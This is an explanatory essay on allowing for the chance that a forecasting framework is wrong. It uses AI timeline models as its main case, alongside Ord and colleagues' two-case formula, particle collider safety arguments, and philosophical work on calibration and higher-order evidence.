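# Allowing for the chance that a forecasting framework is wrong, with AI timelines as the main case

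## What a forecasting framework is and how it can be wrong

A forecasting framework is the theory, model structure and calculations that turn evidence into a forecast. Climate scientists use one to predict temperatures from greenhouse gas emissions, and astronomers use one to estimate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth from a few sightings. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use such frameworks to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, and they call these estimates timelines. A timeline is usually a probability distribution, with a median date and a spread of earlier and later dates around it. Even a wide spread covers only the uncertainty built into the model.

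The AI Futures Project, a research organization that publishes AI forecasts, uses the simulation in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) to forecast when AI will reach several milestones. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, entered his own estimates for the simulation's parameters, which produced a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The AI Futures Project reported that Halstead found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, mostly to account for things the simulation leaves out. For example, AI systems might gain technical skill faster than they become trustworthy enough to work alone. Halstead also allowed for "unknown unknowns".

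*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives its three authors' final forecasts, which differ widely. Daniel Kokotajlo gave an 80% probability that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Eli Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All three forecasts are explicitly conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered slowdown would not count against them. Any forecast taken straight from a model is also conditional on the framework being good enough for the question, though forecasters state this condition less often.

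### Parameter uncertainty and framework risk

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values in a model whose structure the forecaster takes as given. Framework risk is the chance that the framework itself is inadequate for the question.

Forecasters routinely account for uncertainty about the values in a model. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR, an AI evaluation organization, gave each uncertain quantity a low and a high value, then ran his model many times with values drawn from between them. The median run reached 99% automation of AI research and development (R&D) in 2032. Kwa also varied one quantity at a time and found that the median date depended most on how fast research gets harder and how fast added capability turns into automated tasks.

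That exercise cannot reveal an error in the equations. Kwa's curve for the automated share of R&D approaches 100% but never reaches it, so no choice of values gives an AI that does all of the work. The AI Futures Model's curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so at some capability level AI does all the coding. If one of these structures is right for coding, the other rules out what will happen, and wider ranges of values would not help. Kwa chose his curve as a deliberately conservative assumption and called the 105% "somewhat arbitrary".

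Modellers can turn a doubt about a model's structure into a doubt about the value of a parameter. For example, forecasters disagree about whether AI's progress on long tasks follows an exponential trend or something steeper. The AI Futures Project represented this disagreement as a single number in its model, and Kwa reported that changing the number could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Adding parameters only works for failures that someone has already thought of, and it makes the model more complex. The AI Futures Model had 33 parameters when Kwa wrote, against 8 in his own, and he warned that complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand.

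### Theory, model and calculation

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, divided the ways to fail more finely. They were writing about reports that put tiny probabilities on catastrophes, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. They argued that such a report gives the probability of catastrophe assuming its argument is sound, so the reader still has to ask how likely the argument is to be sound. Risk analysts usually address this by separating model uncertainty from parameter uncertainty. Ord and colleagues thought this too crude because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and failures of the background theory.

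They therefore ask whether the theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For an asteroid, the theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model adds the observed positions, speeds and masses, along with decisions about what to leave out, such as the other planets or the asteroid's inner structure. The calculation then derives a probability of impact from the model.

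A theory or model is adequate if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the question requires, even if it is not strictly true. Newtonian mechanics is false but adequate for most purposes, though not for the orbits of electrons. Adequacy therefore depends on the question. A climate model that gets global temperature right may not help someone who needs to predict local rainfall, and a trend that predicts next year's AI benchmark scores may not help predict when the Automated Coder will arrive.

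Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat, but the modern figure is about 4.5 billion. Nobody at the time knew of radioactive decay, which generates heat inside the planet. Ord and colleagues say that a geologist who left out radioactivity today would be making a modelling mistake, whereas Kelvin's error came from a gap in the physics of his day.

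The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, on March 1, 1954, were expert physicists with every reason to be careful. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, nearly twice the top of their range. Their theory was sound, but their model of the reactions left out lithium-7, one of the materials in the device, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one of the crew.

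NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. Control software from the contractor Lockheed Martin gave its output in Imperial units, but the NASA software that received it expected metric units.

AI timeline forecasts can fail in their theory, their model or their calculation. The theory is that more computing power and better algorithms yield more capable AI in a regular way, and that AI which speeds up research will bring the next AI sooner. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) identifies one contested assumption in this theory, that going from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches top experts in every field is just another research milestone. People with long timelines usually reply that this step depends on outside factors, such as gathering data in fields far from AI. In the model, Kwa and the AI Futures Project use different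 equations for how human labour and computing power combine. Kwa's version implies that unlimited computing power would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed staff, which Lifland thought implausible. The calculation is done in code, where the AI Futures Project has replaced an approximation that no longer held.

### How a scaling-based timeline model works

The frameworks that matter most here are those that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls compute-centric models. These project AI progress from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation. They work in four broad steps, each resting on an assumption that could be false without this showing in any parameter range.

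The modeller begins by projecting computing power and algorithmic progress. The two combine into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same capability with half the computation, effective compute doubles. Kwa assumed that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and that efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, which makes a thirteenfold annual rise in effective compute at the start. His equation for efficiency, *S*, is

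d*S*/d*t* = *R* × *S*^(1−β)

Here *R* is research output and β sets how much harder each further gain becomes. Research output rises with labour and compute. It also rises as AI takes over tasks, because human researchers can concentrate on the rest. With half the tasks automated, each remaining task gets twice the labour, and with 99% automated, a hundred times as much.

This step assumes that the trends continue in the same form. Kwa expected any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers no later than 2035, barring a deliberate slowdown or a "wall" in AI progress. By a wall he meant something like slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, no architectural breakthroughs, and no new ways for the laboratories to use their resources productively. His range for β, from 0.3 to 1, allows for gains that become steadily harder but not for gains that run out.

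Next, the modeller maps effective compute to some measure of capability. A common choice is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. Kwa thought the time horizon too poorly defined for the job and mapped effective compute directly to the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do:

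share automated = σ( *v* × [log(effective compute) − log *E*] )

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how steeply the curve climbs. Under Kwa's range for *v*, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73%.

Measurements of capability are noisy, but a modeller can include that noise in the simulation. For example, Cotra reports that the next Claude model, Opus 4.6, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. The measure may also not track the ability that matters, and this worry has grown as METR has moved to harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are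 improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, while progress continued on tasks that a computer can check. If automating research depends on the kind of judgment needed to design evaluations, a forecast based on precise measurements of the checkable tasks could still give the wrong date.

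The modeller must then choose the level that counts as the milestone. In the original AI Futures Model, this was the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and Lifland's median was about 125 years. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a software engineer who spends a quarter of a forty-year career on engineering does only ten years of it, so ten years should be plenty and one month at 80% reliability might be enough. Even a range from one month to 125 years assumes that some time horizon corresponds to the milestone, and Lifland and colleagues have since written that it is unclear whether any finite value does. They now give most weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers.

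Forecasters also interpret milestones differently. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The researchers' median date for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines, was 2116. If a forecaster chooses a level with one milestone in mind and readers have the other in mind, the forecast can be decades out even if the calculations are correct.

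In the last step, the simulation, the computer draws a value for each parameter from its range, runs the equations forward and records when the milestone arrives, repeating this until the dates form a distribution. Kwa drew his assumed quantities independently of one another. He found that timelines after 2036 required both strongly diminishing returns and slow automation. Independent draws rarely produce that combination, but the two could share a cause, for example if the tasks that resist automation are also the ones on which research progress depends. Late dates would then be more likely than the simulation shows, even if every individual range were correct. Kwa would have liked to check the model against data from before 2026, but thought this was probably infeasible because the model's main effect is the automation of research by AI, and AI automated little research before 2025.

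### Evidence about the question and evidence about the forecaster

First-order evidence bears directly on the question a forecaster wants to answer. For example, a new time-horizon measurement is first-order evidence about when the Automated Coder will arrive. Higher-order evidence bears on how well the forecaster has judged, or can judge, the first-order evidence. A forecaster's record of past mistakes is higher-order evidence.

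The same observation can change a framework's forecast and be evidence against the framework. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from a METR report on Anthropic, that AI was speeding up AI progress at the company by a factor of 1.7. This was a reason to expect the milestones sooner, but also a reason to trust their model less, because even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by that month.

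People who accept all of this still disagree about what a forecaster should believe and report. Risk analysts such as Ord and colleagues split the forecast into a case where the framework is sound and a case where it is broken, and weight each by its probability. Calibrationists in epistemology hold that confidence in a conclusion should match one's expected reliability in reaching it. Other epistemologists would let the forecaster keep a well-supported conclusion until someone finds a specific fault, even if that means holding a belief while doubting that it is rational, a position known as level-splitting. Statisticians who practise Bayesian model averaging combine the predictions of rival models, weighting each by its probability given the data. Others decline to put a precise probability on a failure that nobody can yet describe.

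## Splitting the forecast into a sound case and a broken case

Suppose experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues think it naive to adopt this figure directly, because it assumes that the experts' argument is sound, and among a billion arguments that look equally solid, many will have a hidden flaw. The overall probability also has to include the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens.

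Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The axioms of probability then give

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, P(not A) is the probability that the argument is flawed, and P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if it is flawed. The experts have given only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to know the other quantities accurately, but crude guesses are enough to change how we should read the experts' figure.

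In their example, the reader finds the argument very solid and gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. The broken case contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the sound case adds only about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed. Ord and colleagues suspect that one in a thousand is too low for the chance of a flaw, judging by how often journals retract papers.

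The formula also covers experts who call something impossible. In that case P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) need not be.

Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) distinguishes a model's internal confidence from the external confidence a person should have after allowing for the model being wrong. His most extreme example is a creationist who calculated the odds against a living cell assembling by chance at 10^4,478,296 to one, then gave these as the odds that God had created the cell. Alexander accepts that the arithmetic is probably right. But the calculation covers only proteins coming together completely at random, and the creationist left out the probability that life arose in some other way.

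### The formula applied to timelines

For a timeline forecast, X is the arrival of a milestone by some year. Let m be the model output and q the framework risk. The fallback, f, is what the forecaster would believe if they learned that the framework was broken. The formula becomes

forecast = (1 − q)m + qf

If a model gives an 80% chance of the milestone by a certain year, the forecaster still has to allow for the model's framework being wrong. Suppose they put that framework risk at 0.3 and would give the milestone a 30% chance if the framework were wrong. The sound case then contributes 0.7 × 80%, or 56%, and the broken case contributes 0.3 × 30%, or 9%, for a forecast of 65%.

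If the forecaster would have believed 80% without the model, the two parts are 56% and 24%, and the forecast stays at 80%. Doubt about a framework therefore does not change a forecast by itself. The formula can be rearranged as m − q(m − f), so the size of the change is the framework risk multiplied by the gap between the model and the fallback. With a fallback of 30%, that is 0.3 × 50, or 15 points. A forecaster who accepts a framework risk of 0.3 but has no idea what fallback to use can say only that the answer lies between 56% and 86%.

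A forecaster with a whole distribution applies the formula to each year separately. The figures below are invented, and framework risk is 0.3 throughout.

| Milestone arrives by | Model output | Fallback | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 2035 | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| 2045 | 95% | 45% | 80% |

The median moves only from 2030 to about 2032, but the probability that the milestone has not arrived by 2045 rises from 5% to 20%. If it hasn't arrived by then, this forecaster should think it about 82% likely that the framework was broken, because the broken case accounts for that share of the 20%.

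To estimate framework risk, Ord and colleagues multiply the chances that the theory (T) and the model (M) are adequate and that the calculations (C) are correct:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The chance that the model is right depends on whether the theory is right, but the code can calculate correctly either way. A forecaster who gives the theory an 85% chance of being right, the model an 85% chance if the theory is right, and the code a 97% chance of calculating correctly should think the whole framework is about 70% likely to be sound (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.97). A framework risk of 0.3 could come from an estimate like this.

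Many steps that each look safe can still add up to a large risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a small part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The part concerns the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and has seven components. Being 95% confident in the overall claim required about 99.3% confidence in each component. This calculation multiplies the probabilities of the components, which treats them as independent. If the same circumstances tend to make several components fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product.

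### Why doubt moves extreme probabilities most

When a model gives a probability of one in a billion, a fallback lower than that can hardly change the forecast. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is broken, a fallback of zero would lower the forecast only to 0.999 in a billion, while a fallback of one in a thousand would multiply it by about a thousand. Ord and colleagues point out that the reverse holds for a model that is almost certain of something, because nearly any fallback is then lower. For middling probabilities, the fallback could easily be higher or lower than the model's figure, so doubt could push the forecast up or down.

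Ord and colleagues think their method matters mainly for very improbable events with very high stakes. An extra 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but barely changes a risk of 10%. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths also deserves attention in a way that the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

This restriction depends on how likely a flaw is. In the timeline example, a framework risk of 0.001 would lower the 80% forecast only to 79.95%, while a risk of 0.3 would lower it to 65%. A forecaster who thinks a timeline framework has a substantial chance of being wrong has to apply the formula to ordinary probabilities as well.

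### Whether a flawed model errs equally in both directions

Alexander uses an election example to answer the objection that a mistake in a model could have made its answer too low as easily as too high, so that the possible errors cancel. In the example, a forecasting site's model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and nothing else is known about the race. Alexander would be much less confident than that, because more than once in a billion times a political scientist builds a confused model, a programmer leaves in a serious bug, or a staff member publishes the figures with the candidates swapped.

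The objector can reply that a bug might have hidden an even higher true figure, such as 999,999,999,999 in a trillion. Alexander answers that the forecaster gave the incumbent a 50% chance before seeing the model, and only strong evidence could justify moving far from there. A flaw in the model weakens the evidence, so the forecaster should move back towards 50%. He adds that if an insane person hallucinated an angel who gave the incumbent the same odds, nobody would accept the figure on the grounds that it was as likely to be too low as too high.

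In the formula, the prior serves as the fallback. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly flawed and the fallback is 50%, the incumbent's chance of losing is about 1 in 2,000, half a million times the model's estimate. Alexander notes that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time. With that as the fallback, the chance of losing is about 1 in 10,000.

His second case is a lottery with a billion players, one of whom is Bob. The organizers may have rigged it, in which case the usual model of a lottery is wrong. But there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance is one in a billion whether the model is sound or broken, and the fallback equals the model output. Alexander allows one exception, which is that the lottery commissioner might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning and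 its probability is above one in a billion, it accounts for most of Bob's chance.

In a comment on Alexander's post, one reader gave a different answer to the objection, which works even if errors are balanced. The reader measured the strength of evidence by how much it multiplies the odds. Evidence that doubles the odds takes someone from 50% to 67%. If they are unsure whether it leaves the odds unchanged or quadruples them, they should average 50% and 80%, which gives 65% rather than 67%.

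The same calculation works for a timeline. A forecast of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If the right odds are equally likely to be four times higher or four times lower, the probability is either 94% or 50%, which averages to 72%. For a one-in-a-billion risk that is equally likely to be a thousand times too high or too low, the average is about one in two million, 500 times the original figure. So even when the odds are equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor, the uncertainty lowers a high probability and raises a very low one. Lopsided errors can behave differently, and a second commenter constructed a case where more uncertainty first lowered the probability and then raised it.

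Alexander's own reply needs an agreed prior, which an election has and many questions about AI do not. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a post about catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), responds to someone who thinks that uncertainty should cap confidence in doom at about 80%. The writer sees no particular reason to set the cap at 80% rather than 1% or 0.1%. Someone hearing for the first time that AGI might cause a catastrophe could reasonably put the chance at 0.1%. Anyone who says 30% is therefore already relying heavily on their own reasoning about AI, and would not have to trust it much more to say 90%.

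The last claim is true of odds but not of the two-case formula. Going from 0.1% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 430, while going from 30% to 90% multiplies them by only 21. But if the argument makes catastrophe almost certain when it is sound, and the fallback forecast is 0.1%, then a forecast of 30% means giving the argument a 30% chance of being sound, and a forecast of 90% means giving it a 90% chance. A person could easily hold the first view and reject the second.

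### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people worried that its collisions between gold nuclei might produce strangelets. These are hypothetical particles that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth.

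In response, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used astronomy to put an upper limit on the risk. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and the Moon and the stars have survived them. But a strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would travel at close to the speed of light and probably break up. One made in a collider, where two beams meet head-on, might be slow enough to survive. They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide almost head-on in space.

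Slow strangelets from these collisions would come to rest in the gas between the stars, end up inside newly formed stars, and set off explosions much like supernovas. Astronomers see about five supernovas every thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues judged that someone would have noticed if strangelets raised that rate by half. This implies that a single collision has less than a 1 in 10^19 chance of making a dangerous strangelet. With 20 billion collisions a year in the experiments, the yearly risk is under 2 in a billion. Dar and colleagues concluded that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

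Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The broken case then contributes more than the stated risk if the chance of disaster, given a mistake, is above about 1 in 1.5 million.

The physicist Adrian Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had already argued that we can trust a limit on a risk only as far as we can trust every assumption behind it. He looked for assumptions that could fail. Strangelets might, for example, last for more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. Strangelets made in a collider could then destroy the Earth, even though nearly all of those made in space would decay before reaching a star.

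Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also found a mistake in how Dar and colleagues interpreted their result. They wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a limit of 2 in a billion a year is compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point in that period. Kent stressed that the figure is an upper limit, so the true risk could be zero, and is zero if current theory is right. A reader who puts 2 in a billion into the formula as the probability in the sound case is therefore assuming the worst that the argument allows.

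In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified another gap in the reasoning. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. Ord and colleagues rightly treat this as a flaw in an important safety argument. But after correcting for it, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators at less than 1 in 10^12 a year, which is lower than the limit from Dar and colleagues. A flaw in a safety argument need not mean that the danger was greater than stated, although their correction relies on a complex model of planet formation and could itself be wrong. RHIC made its last collisions in February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). Its 25 years without disaster don't show whether the risk was one in a million or one in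 a trillion.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was that it might create black holes. In online discussions, some people put the chance of disaster as low as 1 in 10^25, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Alexander replied that someone who is 99% sure of this argument can use it to reduce their estimate only a hundredfold, because in the remaining 1% of cases they are back at whatever they believed before. The argument did have a possible gap, since black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth while slower ones from the LHC stayed inside it. Physicists closed the gap with a separate argument based on the survival of dense stars.

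Ord and colleagues asked how small the numbers in the broken case would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths, the world's population at the time, and left aside the loss of future generations. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. The probability of disaster must then be no more than 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or 1.5 × 10^−7. The broken case alone must stay under this limit, so

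P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10^−7

Ord and colleagues thought it very bold to put the chance of a flaw in the LHC safety argument much below one in a thousand, but they allowed 1 in 10,000 for the sake of argument. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, since people have very little idea what the number should be. They stressed that the figures were only illustrations and said that the existing safety report should not settle the question. In the published version (2010), they concluded that the risks from the LHC were larger than the official estimates.

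Their conclusion depends on the 0.15%, and there is a good case for a lower number. A commenter on Alexander's post argued that the fallback probability of a black-hole disaster is itself tiny. The standard theories of physics do not predict black holes at the LHC's energies. String theory allows them, but it also predicts that they evaporate almost at once. If string theory is wrong, the natural assumption is that the LHC makes no black holes. A disaster would require an unknown theory in which black holes both form and last. Similarly, Kent noted that the flaws he had found in the strangelet limit did not affect the separate theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets existing or forming at RHIC.

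The fallback is therefore what someone should believe after losing one argument, with the rest of their knowledge intact. A physicist who trusts the rest of physics could reasonably set it below 0.15%, and the objection to the LHC would then fail. But there is a limit to how low it can go. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis of the black-hole risk, mentioned probabilities under 1 in 10^40 in a talk. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the overall risk could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 1 in 10^36. Nobody could be that confident while supposing that the physics behind the estimate is mistaken.

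### Pencils and the regress of doubt

Ord and colleagues considered two objections to their own argument. The first is that it would forbid everything. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so the tiny chance of an unknown disaster would seem to count against dropping one. They reply that there is no plausible way dropping a pencil could do this, so the world seems just as likely to end if one does not drop it, and the two expected losses balance. The same reasoning applies to Bob's lottery ticket but not to the collider, because people have described specific mechanisms that could cause a disaster if the experiment is run but not if the collider is left off.

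Kent faced a related complaint, that strict limits on catastrophic risk would stop much of human activity. He thought it premature to worry before someone had produced specific examples, and believed that further theoretical research and cautious preliminary experiments could have greatly reduced the limit for RHIC. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, treats the complaint as a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which the promise or threat of an enormous outcome outweighs its tiny probability. The essay argues that the complaint does not apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for it are far from tiny. The timeline examples do not depend on tiny probabilities either.

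The second objection is that the argument applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake. They agree, and work through the effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that a reader should take safety reports at face value. In their first example, the reader then gives 90% weight to the experts' figure of one in a billion and 10% weight to the adjusted figure of one in a million. The result is about one in ten million, which is a tenth of the adjusted figure but still a hundred times the experts' figure.

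The estimate of how likely an argument is to be wrong could itself be wrong. Ord and colleagues note in passing that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because that would take a further argument at a higher level, which could fail too. A commenter on Alexander's post gave an example of where this seems to lead. Someone is 90% sure that an object belongs to a certain category, then learns that the method they used to reach 90% gives the wrong answer one time in ten, so they drop to 81%. Applying the same correction again takes them to 72.9%, and if they keep going they end up near zero.

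Multiplying 90% by 90% leaves out the chance that the claim is true even if the argument is broken. If that chance is 50%, the first round gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%, or 86%. Repeating the step would still eventually bring the person down to 50%, which amounts to ignoring the argument. Another commenter objected that each round has to bring new information, and that someone who has already allowed for the chance that their method fails cannot count it again. Each new doubt can also be smaller than the last. If the chance of error is 10% at the first level, 1% at the second, 0.1% at the third and so on, the chance that there is no error at any level settles at about 89%.

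Uncertainty about the size of the framework risk does not require another round of adjustment either. Suppose the forecaster in the timeline example thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The first value gives a forecast of 75% and the second gives 55%. The average forecast is 65%, the same as with a framework risk of 0.3.

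## Matching confidence to one's own reliability

A pilot flying to Hawaii realizes that she may be short of fuel. She calculates from her gauges that she has enough. Ground control then warns her that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that height who do this kind of calculation get the right answer only half the time. Her reasoning was in fact sound and the gauges do show that she has enough fuel, but she cannot tell this from how clear her thinking feels.

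The philosopher Adam Elga devised this case. Calibrationists hold that the pilot's credence, her degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, should fall to 0.5. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, explains why this figure is tempting. The natural answer would have seemed to be 0.6 if ground control had told the pilot that such calculations are right 60% of the time.

Schoenfield builds calibrationism from two principles, Bridge and Independence. Under Bridge, a person's credence in a conclusion should equal their expected reliability about it. If they are unsure how reliable they are, they average the possible levels of reliability, weighting each by its probability. Under Independence, they have to work out their reliability without using the reasoning in doubt.

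Independence rules out using a piece of reasoning to dismiss doubts about that same reasoning. Suppose an overconfident pilot accepts that pilots in her position are right only half the time, but concludes that she must be right this time because she has calculated that there is enough fuel. An impaired pilot with the wrong answer could make the same argument. A forecaster makes the same mistake by dismissing doubts about a timeline model because the model's own equations imply 2030.

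Calibrationists treat disagreement as the same kind of warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* quotes Elga's rule for someone whose adviser disagrees with them. They should ask how likely, before thinking the question through, they would have thought themselves to be right, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Those circumstances can include how much coffee each person has had, but not the disputed reasoning. If the two are equally reliable, the answer is 50%.

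A hit rate also accounts for both the framework risk and the fallback in the two-case formula. Suppose that events given an 80% chance under comparable frameworks happen 65% of the time. That 65% already includes the occasions when a framework was wrong and the event happened anyway. A forecaster who moves from 80% to 65% on this evidence should not then subtract more for framework risk.

### Why the pilot should not just trust her answer

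Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, describe an anaesthetist, Anton, who works out from complex medical evidence that his patient needs dose B rather than dose A. The hospital's chef then tells Anton that he put mind-altering mushrooms in his breakfast, and that doctors in this state choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were in fact harmless, but Anton has no reason to doubt the chef.

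Anton could accept that his reasoning is probably impaired and still be nearly certain that dose B is right. Sliwa and Horowitz imagine him saying he doesn't care whether he is rational and asking for the syringe. They think he should be 60% confident in B.

They also argue that Anton's certainty would lead him into a kind of bad reasoning that epistemologists call bootstrapping. Suppose he chooses doses for twenty more patients, is nearly certain each time, and never checks how the patients did. Looking back, he counts about twenty correct doses. Someone who is right 60% of the time has only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of getting twenty in a row, so Anton concludes that the mushrooms can't have affected him. But his only evidence for that record is his own confidence. If he had been 60% confident in each dose, he would have expected about twelve correct doses and learned nothing about the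 mushrooms. A forecaster makes the same mistake by counting a model's unresolved predictions as successes.

The argument about betting starts from a similar mismatch. In Dorst's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2020), a sleep-deprived student correctly answers a maths problem with 427, but a teaching assistant wrongly says the answer is way off. If the student stays confident in 427 while believing that the evidence doesn't support it, they should be willing to bet that their evidence is misleading. In Whiting's *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, a detective thinks the butler is innocent but also thinks this belief is irrational. The detective lets the butler go and asks colleagues to prevent the release. Some philosophers accept such combinations of belief, or think the student should ignore the assistant, and the next section gives their reasons.

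Calibrationists still have to explain why a pilot who reasoned perfectly should give up a correct answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miriam Schoenfield's later work explains this by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10:00. Likewise, believing whatever the gauges show is the better plan for a pilot who can carry it out, but a pilot who might be hypoxic can't count on doing so.

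Sophie Horowitz objected that this reasoning would also recommend plans such as eating a sandwich before thinking. She added that the best plan may differ from person to person, so the reasoning can't justify one rule for everyone. Neither objection is a serious problem in forecasting, because plans that improve a forecaster's thinking are welcome, and a forecaster with an excellent record should adjust less than one with a poor record.

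### Roush's recalibration rule

A person may be more reliable at some levels of confidence than at others. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, represents this with a calibration curve. For a claim H, the curve gives the objective probability *y* that H is true when the person's credence in it is *x*:

PR(H | P(H) = *x*) = *y*

P stands for the person's credences and PR for objective probability. Roush's rule is that someone who learns that their credence is *x*, and that the curve gives *y* at that point, should move to *y*:

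new P(H) = P(H | P(H) = *x* and PR(H | P(H) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

If a forecaster finds that 65% of the events they put at 80% happened, and has no reason to think the next case is different, they should report 65% the next time they arrive at 80%. The correction can also raise a probability. In an example from Christensen (2016), *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, a weather forecaster arrives at a 60% chance of rain on the day of a planned picnic. On learning that wishful thinking often distorts their forecasts, the forecaster should think rain more likely.

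Roush derives the rule from two assumptions: credences should obey the laws of probability, and they should match what the evidence indicates about objective probabilities. If both assumptions hold, a person with credence *x* who believes that the objective probability is *y* cannot reasonably stay at *x*. Moving to *y* also assumes that people update by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian method.

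Few people have enough data to draw such a curve. A warning that the plane is above 10,000 feet doesn't tell the pilot whether she has hypoxia, or whether it would make her overestimate or underestimate her fuel. Roush therefore gives a version for uncertain evidence, which in simplified form is

new P(H) = *x* × P(reliable) + *f* × P(off)

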